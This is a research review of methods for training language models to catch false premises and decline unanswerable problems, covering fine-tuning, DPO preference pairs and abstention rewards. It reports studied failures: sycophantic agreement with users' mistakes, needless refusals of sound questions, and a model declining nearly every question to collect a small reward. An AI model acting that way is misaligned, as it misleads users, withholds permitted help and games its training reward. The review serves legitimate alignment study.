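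When a premise really was false, the explanations were better but uneven. Hu and colleagues scored them by their word overlap with human-written explanations, which doesn't measure whether they are true. In the ten randomly chosen examples they published, the model missed one false premise, explaining that lithium can't burn because it is a metal. It flagged the other nine, but at least two of its corrections were faulty. Asked whether a spider's shell helps it breathe, the model labelled the question tricky but then said that the shell does not help, which accepts that spiders have shells. In another correction, it dated the camera obscura to 1839, centuries too late. A model can therefore detect most false premises and still leave people with the same mistake or a new one.

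### Detect, correct, answer

*From Misleading Queries to Accurate Answers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits training into three rounds, whereas MACAW learned to flag and explain errors in one. Each round starts from the model that the previous round produced. The model learns first to detect whether a question contains an error, then to rewrite a faulty question as a sound one, and finally to answer the corrected question. One test question asks in which "England football game" Malcolm Smith was named most valuable player. The original model answered the FA Premier League. After the three rounds, the model answered that the game was American football, not English, and named Super Bowl XLVIII.

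The training data came from HaluEval, a test set for made-up content that pairs each question with a background passage. Another language model inserted small errors into the questions. Li, Liu and colleagues kept an altered question only if it was close to the original and drew a wrong answer more than half of the time. They measured closeness as one minus the ratio of single-character changes to the length of the longer question, and required a value above 0.8.

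One original question asks when DuPont's high-strength fibre, the subject of a lawsuit, was developed. Changing "high" to "low" led to the wrong year in two of three attempts, so that version passed the second filter. Changing the name of the other company in the lawsuit did not change the answers, so that version failed. The filter therefore favours false premises that cause wrong answers. A model trained on the questions that pass gets less practice with false premises that don't affect the answer, although a person would still want to hear about those.

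The final set had 4,000 original questions and 4,000 altered ones. For the rewriting round, the training error was the difference in meaning between the model's rewrite u and the original question v, written as 1 − cos(u, v), where u and v stand for lists of numbers that represent the two sentences. (The published formula has a stray minus sign, which would reward rewrites for drifting away from the original.)

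The table compares this method with plain fine-tuning on the same data. It gives the percentage of correct judgements about whether an answer to an altered question contained made-up content. The judgement is yes or no, so guessing scores about 50%.

| Model | Untrained | Plain fine-tuning | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2 | 48.1 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 51.1 | 58.6 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.6 | 53.2 | 66.9 |
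| Qwen2.5 14B | 54.3 | 60.7 | 71.3 |

The three-stage method beat plain fine-tuning in every case, although the smallest model still scored barely above chance. For Llama 3 8B, most of the gain came from the first round, which taught the model to detect errors and added 12.5 points. The rewriting round added 0.9 points and the answering round 3.9. For Llama 3.2 3B, the answering round added the most, at 3.8 points, followed by the first round at 2.2 and the rewriting round at 0.3. The test favours the first round because both ask for yes-or-no answers, and it doesn't measure the quality of the model's corrections.

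Results on ordinary questions were better than they had been with MACAW. On CQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense not used in training, Qwen2 7B improved from 70.4% to 78.8%. Llama 3 8B improved from 70.8% to 76.4%, whereas plain fine-tuning made it slightly worse. Li, Liu and colleagues also made an altered version of CQA, on which all four models improved by about five to seven points. But the alterations add distracting details, such as a car that vibrates after a visit to the mechanic, and don't necessarily make any premise false.

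The HaluEval results are also limited evidence about false premises. Each question comes with a passage that contains the relevant facts, so the model can find many of the errors by comparing the question with the passage, much as it would find a contradiction within a question. That is useful when a person asks about a document, but it doesn't show that the model can correct someone from its own knowledge. Some of the "misleading" questions also contain no error. In one published example, the only change is to say that a stadium in Atlanta is "in the United States".

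The trained model may also flag too many questions. After the first round, Qwen2 7B flagged errors in 13.5% of the original HaluEval questions, the same kind of question that the training had labelled as sound, and in 10.4% of the ordinary CQA questions. Li, Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the standard test sets contain misleading questions, and they point out that the untrained model's HaluEval score rose from 54.5% to 57.2% when they removed the flagged ones. The score would also rise if the flagged questions were simply harder than average, which they might be. Unless people check a sample, we can't tell whether the 13.5% are mostly real errors in the test set or mostly false challenges.

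Questions in FalseQA and the altered HaluEval questions typically contain one error each. Real questions can contain several, and a single label with a short explanation may leave some uncorrected. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) describes a dataset of 1,140 questions, built partly from FalseQA, that combine errors such as a false premise and an internal contradiction.

### False premises about pictures

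A question about a picture can also assume something false, such as that there is a dog in a photograph of a cat. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training and test set for such questions. One model picks out a fact in a photograph, such as the meaning of a sign, and writes a short caption that includes it. A second model then writes a question that assumes either that fact or a false substitute and asks about something else. The facts fall into thirteen types, including the colour and number of objects, people's emotions and common sense.

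Li, Fang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that accepts images, with supervised fine-tuning on replies that examine the premise before answering. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the right format, the right answer, and reasoning that another model judged coherent. The share of questions that Qwen judged correctly rose from 75.9% to 79.5%.

The other published figures are the precision of each verdict, which rose from 84.0% to 86.2% for "false premise" and from 70.9% to 74.9% for "true premise". The three figures together fit a test set in which half of the questions are sound. By rough calculation from them, detection rose from about 64% to 70%, while the false-challenge rate fell from about 12% to 11%. The improvement is small, but it didn't come from challenging more sound questions. The published results cover only the two steps together, so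 the supervised step's contribution is unknown. The same automatic process wrote both the training and the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on questions that people ask.

### Does training activate knowledge or add it?

If Hu and colleagues are right that the model already contains the knowledge needed to correct false premises, a developer needs only enough examples to train it to use that knowledge routinely. Otherwise someone has to supply the facts, and there is no limit to how many facts questions can get wrong.

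The size of FalseQA is good evidence for their view. Its 1,187 short explanations can't contain the facts needed for 687 new questions about foxes, clocks and seasons, so the model must have learned most of those facts earlier. Results from newer models also support this view. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested requests that misrepresent how equivalent drugs are related. Leading models complied with up to 100% of them, although they had the knowledge to see the mistake, and fine-tuning on such requests raised the rejection rate to nearly 100%. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which models could correct a falsehood but don't mention it because the request is for a routine task.

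In a more controlled case, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods for ten kinds of bad behaviour, without using text written by a stronger model. The best method for reducing deception in Gemma 2 2B used pairs of prompts, much as FalseQA does. The prompts in each pair are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, such as the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. For the false version, the model learns to give a short, fixed correction followed by the answer it had given when asked plainly. For the true version, it learns to answer without objecting.

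Gemma itself generated all the answers in this training set, and the planted falsehoods came from short lists of capitals, currencies and the like. Training also left unchanged the parts of the network that earlier research links to factual recall. It closed 82% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, and new facts can explain very little of that gain. But the score comes from tests of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and false premises were only one part of the training. The 82% also overstates the effect because it is the best result from a search over many methods. The experiment shows that training can get a small model to keep to answers it already gives, but it provides less evidence about whether the model can tell which premises are false.

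MACAW's behaviour is harder to explain as activation. Before fine-tuning, it answered that tigers lay eggs, but after fine-tuning on other questions, it answered that they don't. The model may already have contained the fact without producing it in response to a direct question, in which case direct questions underestimate a model's knowledge. Or fine-tuning may have made it more likely to deny things, and the denial happened to be correct here. Its reply to "Did Edison develop any software?" favours the second explanation, because it began with "Tricky question" even though the question doesn't assume that he did.

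A model could also do well on FalseQA by learning which words rarely appear together. In ordinary text, "clock" rarely appears with "ears", and "Edison" rarely appears with "software". Pairing each question with a true-premise version only partly prevents this, because the edit that makes a premise true usually also makes it more familiar. Such word patterns would be enough to detect absurd premises, but not plausible ones such as a common myth about cancer.

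Hu and colleagues concede that it is hard to establish which facts a model has learned, and they didn't check how many of the remaining errors came from missing facts. One of the human researchers who competed with the agents in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner proposed collecting about five answers from the model for each fact, using two or three wordings of the question, and keeping only the facts that the model gets right almost every time. Running this check on the facts needed to reject FalseQA's premises, before training, would separate the facts the model had already learned from those it hadn't. If training then raised detection equally for both groups, stored knowledge could not explain the improvement.

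## Can preference pairs make a model favour rebuttal over accommodation?

Preference pairs can probably make a model favour rebuttal over accommodation, provided that the training data also include sound questions on which objecting is the worse reply, but the evidence is indirect. Supervised fine-tuning uses only good corrections, whereas preference optimization also uses the accommodating replies they should replace and trains the model to favour the corrections. No published study seems to have tested preference pairs on false-premise questions in text with direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, or tested KTO, a related method that learns from single replies marked good or bad. The nearest experiment is the one on pictures by Li, Fang and colleagues, which followed supervised training with reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs. Researchers have mostly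 tested preference pairs on a related problem, whether a model should keep or change its answer when someone disagrees.

Preference training can help only where the model already has the facts. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) tested whether models knew the facts by asking them directly about certain false premises they had gone along with. The models correctly called the premises false 51% to 75% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so these results are limited evidence that the models knew the facts.

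### One pair and its loss

A pair consists of one question and two replies. For the sun question, the chosen reply might be "The sun has no eyes; it is a ball of hot gas" and the rejected one "The sun has one eye". *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train on such pairs without first fitting a reward model. Training tries to reduce this loss:

L = −log σ(β · m)

m = log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]

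Here x is the question, y⁺ the chosen reply and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y to question x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training. The margin m therefore measures how far the chosen reply has gained on the rejected one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much each unit of margin counts. (A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, the opposite of its effect in the formula from Shapira and colleagues.)

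Before training, the two models are identical, so m is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the correction by 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) and lowers that of "one eye" by 3. The correction is then 7.4 times as likely as before, and "one eye" is a twentieth as likely. The margin is 2 − (−3) = 5, so β · m is 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622 and the loss is 0.474.

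The loss would also be 0.474 if the correction became 1 nat *less* likely and "one eye" 6 nats less likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, found that rejected replies dominate the loss, so DPO can fail to make the chosen replies more likely. One reason is that a log-probability can fall without limit but can't rise above zero. The probability that the rejected reply loses may then go to a third reply that appears in no pair, such as a refusal. Developers can guard against this by fine-tuning on the chosen replies first, or by adding a loss term that directly rewards making them likely.

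### Pairs in both directions

If every pair resembles the one about the sun, every chosen reply objects and every rejected reply goes along. A model can then drive the loss towards zero by objecting to everything, because no pair penalizes an objection. Reverse pairs supply the penalty:

| Question | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| How many eyes does the sun have? | The sun has no eyes; it is a ball of hot gas. | The sun has one eye. |
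| How many eyes does a spider have? | Most spiders have eight. | Spiders don't have eyes; they sense vibrations. |

The true-premise counterparts in FalseQA could supply questions for the second kind of pair. The rejected reply to a sound question shouldn't always be a flat denial. The grading scale that Wang and colleagues used gives its second-lowest mark to a reply that partly answers the question but consists mostly of needless doubt. A model can learn that habit too, unless some of the rejected replies show it. Pairs can also rank two objections, with a true explanation preferred to a false one, such as MACAW's claim that the camera obscura dates from 1839.

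*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a balanced set of preference pairs for opinions that users state outright. Each trivia question yields two pairs, one where the user believes a wrong answer and one where the user believes the right one, which keeps the model from learning to disagree every time. As a control, the experiment includes a training run on the same prompts with the chosen and rejected labels shuffled at random. Any effect that appears in both runs comes from further training in general, not from the preferences.

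Preference training can reverse a bias instead of removing it. In *VaPR* (2025), models answering yes-or-no questions about pictures said "yes" too often before preference training and "no" more often than "yes" afterwards. The paper attributes the change to better perception, which may be part of the explanation, but a bias towards "no" would also make a model deny true premises.

### What else the pairs can teach

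A model will learn any difference between chosen and rejected replies that lowers the loss. In the sun pair, the correction is about twice as long as the accommodating reply. If that holds across the whole set, the model can lower the loss by writing longer replies. In research on factual accuracy, the chosen replies tend to be shorter instead, because removing false statements shortens a reply. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that models trained with DPO learn this difference and write much shorter answers. The researchers therefore kept only pairs in which the chosen reply's length was within 10% of the rejected one's.

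A fixed opening is another shortcut. If every correction begins with "Actually", the model can achieve the full 2-nat gain in the worked example by raising the probability of that first word from 1% to 7.4%, even if the probabilities of the later words stay the same. This is because the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. Varied openings help, as do reverse pairs in which some of the rejected replies begin with "Actually".

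It also matters which model wrote the replies. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3, an open model with published training data, more than doubled its rate of agreeing with users' mistakes during DPO. Much of the DPO data paired a chosen reply from a stronger model with a rejected reply from a weaker one. A further 15 training runs used different pairs of models. The more sycophantic the writer of the chosen replies was compared with the writer of the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the trained model became, even when the pairs covered neutral subjects. Unrelated pairs could therefore partly undo the effect of pairs carefully built to teach a model to correct false premises.

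Training statistics won't reveal such problems. In a comparison run for *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO successfully optimized its objective on pairs about personal advice, but the model still didn't endorse users' actions at the intended rate on new questions.

### Would raters and reward models choose the correction?

The designer of the pairs above knows which reply is right, but developers often let human raters or a reward model choose, and either may pick the accommodating reply. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that both humans and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing reply that agreed with a misconception to one that corrected it. When the researchers added a request for truthful replies to the start of the conversation given to the reward model, picking the top-scoring replies led to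 less sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues measured the problem in public reward models. For each trivia question on which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the questions where agreement scored higher, and rarer on the rest. The users stated their mistake openly ("I think the answer is X"), so the percentage could differ when the mistake is implicit in the question.

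The human data behind such reward models lean towards agreement only slightly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how far replies in three public datasets agreed with users. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this gap came from cases where the user was right. But where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the choice of raters and their instructions matters a great deal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general. Similarly, premise pairs that contain only false premises can teach a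 model to rebut in general.

Most of the accommodation may arise before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every score had reached at least 92% of its level after the preference stage. The preference stage raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. All three of OLMo 3's scores rose by 2 to 4 points, which is hard to reconcile with the other study's finding that its rate more than doubled. The two studies used different tests, so the direction of the change in OLMo 3 is more certain than its size. Repairing only the preference data will probably leave much of the accommodation in place.

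### Stubbornness

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of one-sided pairs. They asked Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions, then spent three turns arguing for a wrong answer if the model had been right, or for the right answer if it had been wrong. They trained one version on DPO pairs that rewarded resisting bad arguments, and another on those pairs plus pairs that rewarded accepting good ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

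| Training | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 71.7 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| Resisting only | 0.7 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| Both | 14.0 | 70.3 | 73.5 | 89.4 |

Resist-only training produced a model that hardly ever changed its answers. Balanced training worked well on safety questions, but on knowledge questions the model still abandoned almost three quarters of its correct answers. The safe option probably has recognizable features, whereas answering a knowledge question requires knowing the particular fact, as does judging a premise.

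*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) reports better results with preference pairs taken from simulated debates about trivia. Half of the test cases called for resisting persuasion and half for accepting it. Without this training, Llama 3.1 70B was right in 58% of cases. Training it only to resist lowered this to 32%, partly because some runs produced a model that refused to answer any questions. Balanced training raised it to 75%. In a smaller model given the balanced training, the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the proposed one predicted with 96% accuracy whether it would switch. So the training apparently taught it to compare the plausibility of the two answers. A model that judged premises this way would catch many false ones, but would also tend to challenge true ones to which it assigned a low probability.

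Training on preference pairs for both resisting pressure and accepting evidence doesn't always resolve the conflict between the two. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four models on four datasets with both kinds of pairs. In 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, at least one measure improved while another got worse. Qwen3 8B yielded to pressure more often on all four datasets after DPO training that was meant only to make it resist.

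### "Resist, Update, Reject"

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also move towards answers attributed to sources other than the user, and move further when the source is described as more accurate. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, studied whether preference training improves or weakens this ability to tell accurate sources from inaccurate ones.

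The model, Qwen2.5 7B, first sees clues that favour one of two answers. Then someone asserts the other answer. The model should resist if the assertion is only social pressure, update its answer if the source is reliable, and reject the claim if the source is right only half the time. In the first experiment, some training pairs rewarded holding firm and others rewarded changing, and a single weight set how much the second kind counted. No label depended on whether the source was reliable. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model responded correctly.

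| Weight on changing | Follows reliable source | Rejects unreliable source | Resists pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67% | 52% | 16% |
| 0 | 0% | 85% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 83% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 82% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% | 56% |
| 1 | 83% | 3% | 36% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% | 31% |

A model that couldn't tell the two sources apart would follow both equally often, and its figures for the two sources would add up to 100%. After training they add up to between 84% and 108%, compared with 119% for the untrained model. Changing the weight therefore only made the model more stubborn or more gullible, and training made it worse at telling the sources apart. Likewise, if no label depends on whether a premise is true, training can change how often a model objects, but it can't teach the model which premises to object to.

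In their second experiment, Yang and Yeung made the labels depend on reliability. Each source stated the probability r that it was right, and the clues fixed the probability p that the model's own answer was right. The model should change its answer exactly when r is greater than p. A source with r = 0.75 should overturn an answer held at 0.70 but not one held at 0.80, so the model can't succeed by memorizing which values of r to trust. DPO on a balanced set of such cases, with an extra loss term to keep the chosen replies likely, raised accuracy from 64% to 84%, averaged over three runs. Stating the rule in the prompt without training gave 72%. After training, the model followed every reliable source and rejected every unreliable one of the kinds it had trained on, and it resisted bare pressure about 74% of the time. It still slightly favoured its own answer, changing it only when r exceeded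 p by about 0.1.

Yang and Yeung then varied the training. DPO reached 85% accuracy when the training set included twins, meaning the same item shown once with a source to follow and once with a source to reject. Without twins it still reached 80%, so the training set needed both cases, but not for the same item. Twins may matter more for premises, because without them a model could sort questions by style. Supervised imitation of the chosen replies, using the set with twins, reached only 50%, which was worse than no training. IPO, another preference loss, reached 86%.

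MACAW learned to separate false premises from true ones by imitation alone, but this result comes from one model and one task. When Ma and colleagues used imitation training on just the chosen replies from their pairs, the conflict between resisting and updating appeared in 6 of 16 combinations, about as often as with DPO.

A larger limitation of the experiment, as evidence about premises, is that its sources state their own reliability. Someone who asks how many eyes the sun has gives no probability that it has any, so the model must judge the premise from its own knowledge. The trained model also tended to accept a source's stated reliability. When an independent audit contradicted it, the model followed the audit in 25% of cases, compared with 46% before training. This matters for false premises because a person who confidently takes something false for granted is rather like a source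 that overstates its accuracy.

Trusting sources and agreeing with users also seem to be partly separate inside models. *Authority Bias in Language Models* reports that removing a pattern linked to trusting sources from Qwen3.5's activations reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points, but agreement with wrong users by only 17. Removing the pattern linked to users reduced agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and with wrong users by 42. A model that has learned when to doubt a source may therefore still go along with a user's false premise.

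## Which rewards teach a model to recognise a problem that has no answer?

The best-supported rewards give a model credit for declining a problem that has no answer and penalise it for declining one that has an answer. Adding a bonus for explaining what is wrong with the problem helps a little more. Nearly all the evidence comes from problems with missing premises, mostly in mathematics, rather than false ones. In reinforcement learning the model learns from scores on its own replies, so a badly chosen score can harm its behaviour.

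### Why answer-only rewards encourage guessing

Developers often train reasoning models on problems with known answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" then always scores 0, while a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average. The model therefore has nothing to gain by declining to answer, even when the problem has no answer.

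In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition mathematics with a reward based only on the final answer. The share of unanswerable word problems that the model declined fell from 30% to 8%.

The details of the training algorithm show why. In GRPO, a common choice, the model writes a group of replies to each question. Training pushes the model towards replies with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one:

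advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give the example of a group with one "I don't know" and one wrong answer. If both earn −1, neither has an advantage, so the model learns nothing from that group. In any group that also contains a right answer, "I don't know" falls below the mean and becomes less likely, so this reward never makes it more likely. If "I don't know" earns 0 and the wrong answer −1, the mean is −0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1, so the model learns to decline rather than answer wrongly.

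Wei and colleagues compared two rewards by training Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with retrieved documents. The ternary reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The binary reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else. Training with the binary reward raised accuracy from 48.8% to 60.3%, but the share of questions the model declined fell from 7.7% to 0.2%. Training with the ternary reward raised accuracy less, to 56.6%, but the model declined 24.0% of questions and its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%.

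### Mixing in problems with no answer

Shi and colleagues tried a simpler fix: replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They started with DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems, many of them from competitions, and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable. It could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. It could also leave a problem unchanged if no subtle change was possible.

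In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, beginning with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, which is enough to work out the erased number. The altered version omits "beginning with 1". A model with answer-only training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Two of the researchers read a random sample of 300 altered problems and judged that 87% of o3-mini's alterations had worked, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's failures were mostly problems that still had an answer or were obviously broken. About one in eight of the "unanswerable" training problems was therefore faulty, and when a problem still had an answer, training rewarded the model for declining to answer instead of solving it. The researchers call the dataset Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), and people checked all 246 problems in its test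 set.

Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The model received a reward of 1 if it answered an answerable problem correctly or replied to an unanswerable one with that exact phrase, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Answer-only training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| SUM: declined | 1% | 73% |
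| GSM8K (school word problems): right | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500: right | 70% | 70% |
| OlympiadBench: right | 25% | 23% |
| Minerva (undergraduate problems): right | 24% | 22% |
| AMC 2023 (competition): right | 55% | 47% |

The last row shows the largest drop, but that set has only 40 problems, so the drop amounts to about three of them. Qwen2.5-7B also went from declining 1% to 81% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, which people had labelled, so it hadn't merely learned to spot problems made by o3-mini. The same mix worked on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2% to 90% on SUM) and Llama 3.1 8B (0% to 75%). It did almost nothing for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which began to decline unanswerable problems reliably only when they made up 30% of its training problems. Larger shares of unanswerable problems lowered accuracy on sound ones further. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B declined about 95% of unanswerable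 problems, but its average accuracy on sound ones fell from about 55% to 45%.

Shi and colleagues counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" as declining. A model that pointed out the missing fact in other words got no credit, so the 1% is probably too low and some of the gain came from learning the phrase. The accuracy figures also don't distinguish answerable problems that the model got wrong from those it needlessly declined.

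### When does declining pay?

The reward implies a definite rule. Let u be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and p its chance of solving the problem if it does have an answer. Answering earns (1 − u)p on average and declining earns u, so the model should answer when

(1 − u)p > u, or equivalently u < p / (1 + p)

If p is 0.8, the model maximises its expected reward by declining once u reaches 0.44. For a very hard problem with p at 0.1, that threshold falls to 0.09, so the model does better by declining even when it is 90% sure that the problem is sound, which is undesirable. A model that is certain the problem has an answer should always guess, because a wrong answer is not penalised.

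*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives a different rule for the ternary reward. Let q be the overall chance that an answer is right, so q = (1 − u)p. Answering earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average and declining earns 0, so the model should answer when q is above 0.5. With p at 0.8, it should decline once u exceeds 0.375. It should also decline a sound question that it has only a 30% chance of getting right, whereas under the SUM reward it should guess.

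The ternary reward therefore treats a faulty question the same way as a question beyond the model's knowledge. This is reasonable for avoiding wrong answers but poorly suited to false premises, because an answer such as "I don't know how many eyes the sun has" leaves the person believing that it has some.

More generally, if declining earns a, the model should answer when q is above (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a:

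| Reward for declining | Answer when q is above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The researchers conclude that a reward of 0 for declining to answer is best because it gives the largest gap between right and wrong answers. But that measure also counts declining as 0, so it favours the reward that matches it. If declining counted as half a right answer, the 0.5 reward would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

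Pan and colleagues wanted to make declining pay more on questions that the model usually gets wrong. The model writes eight replies to each question, and p̂ is the share of right answers among the replies that attempt one. Declining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p̂ and gives up an expected gain of p̂, so they value it at 1 − 2p̂. That is 0.67 if one attempt in six is right, and −0.67 if five in six are. Training adds this amount to the advantage of each reply that declines. (Adding it to the reward would raise the group mean on hard questions and weaken the push towards the few right answers. When Pan and colleagues tried that, accuracy fell by 0.8 points.)

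This adjustment doesn't change when the model should decline. An attempt is still worth 2p̂ − 1, and the reward for declining, 1 − 2p̂, is larger exactly when p̂ is below 0.5. The adjustment only strengthens the incentive to make the same choice, so it is not very surprising that TIAR beat the plain ternary reward on only 17 of the 31 question sets in AbstentionBench, in a single training run.

Training doesn't always produce a model that follows thresholds like these. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to search Wikipedia in several steps before answering. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and declining a fixed amount r, so the model should decline only if its chance of being right is below r. Yet with r at 0.05, a model with no earlier practice at searching declined 99.9% of the questions and got none right, because declining earned a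 small reward every time and was easier to learn than searching well. With r at 0.2, a model first trained on 5,000 worked examples of searching declined 23.9% of the questions and got 48.8% right.

One remedy is to set r, the reward for declining, separately for each question at 1 − p^γ, where p is how often an earlier version of the model answered that question correctly and γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. The method also lowers r whenever the model declines more often than expected. Ignoring that adjustment, with γ at 0.2, answering earns more reward on average than declining when p + p^0.2 is above 1, or when p is above about 0.25. The model trained this way declined 19.2% of the questions and got 52.9% right, which is better than with a fixed reward. With no reward for declining, it got 55.2% right and was wrong on nearly all the rest.

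### Paying for the reason

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for declining an unanswerable problem and for explaining why it has no answer, because "I don't know" alone doesn't tell the person what to fix. For example, if a problem states that cos(arctan x) = x and asks for x² + y, a useful reply points out that y is undefined. The model gets 0.3 for declining and another 0.7 if a small verifier model judges that its explanation matches a reference. On an answerable problem, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining −1.

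The penalty changes the rule considerably. If declining an unanswerable problem earns a, the model should answer when

(1 − u)p > ua − (1 − u), or equivalently u < (1 + p) / (1 + p + a)

When p = 0.8, declining becomes better than answering at u = 0.64 if the explanation is sure to pass (a = 1), and at u = 0.86 if it is sure to fail (a = 0.3). A model that can't say what is missing should therefore be much more certain that the problem has no answer before it declines, which seems right.

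Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 examples, with reasoning and replies written by DeepSeek-V3. They then used the reward to train the model on SUM problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. They tested the model on roughly 2,900 questions from SUM and from the same parts of AbstentionBench as the fine-tuning examples. OpenAI's o4-mini graded the explanations.

| Version | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with the right reason | Sound: right | Sound: declined |
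|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Full training | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| Full, no bonus for the reason | 64.5% | 50.2% | 55.9% | 17.2% |
| Full, no penalty for declining sound problems | 82.4% | 63.8% | 46.1% | 36.2% |
| No unanswerable problems in training | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |

The fully trained model gave the right reason more often than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, which did so 46.5% of the time. Removing the bonus for giving the right reason lowered the trained model's rate by only about five points. Fine-tuning mattered more, since a version trained without it declined 65.1% of the unanswerable problems but gave the right reason for only 8.5%.

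As Liang and colleagues say, the rise in needless refusals was modest, from 18.8% in the untrained model to 20.4% in the full version. But the full version still declined one sound problem in five, even with a penalty of −1. Training without unanswerable problems, shown in the last row of the table, almost eliminated needless refusals and gave accuracy ten points higher.

### Giving the verdict first

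A reasoning model can detect that a problem lacks necessary information and still answer it. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used another model to examine the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek model had detected the gap in 45.3% of faulty problems but declined to answer only 18.6% of them. In the rest, it typically assumed a value and continued.

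Judge-Then-Solve, a method from Gu and colleagues, makes the model write a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable" before it tries to solve the problem. After "unanswerable" it must stop and decline. Gu and colleagues taught the model this format with 1,091 examples, then trained it by reinforcement learning on a missing-premise dataset by Fan and colleagues. The model earns rewards for following the format and for acting consistently with its verdict, by declining after "unanswerable" or giving any answer, right or wrong, after "answerable". The task reward is 1 for a right answer or for declining a faulty problem, −1 for declining a sound problem and 0 otherwise. A length term, worth at most 0.1, favours shorter replies when the model fails to decline a faulty problem and longer ones when it fails on a sound problem.

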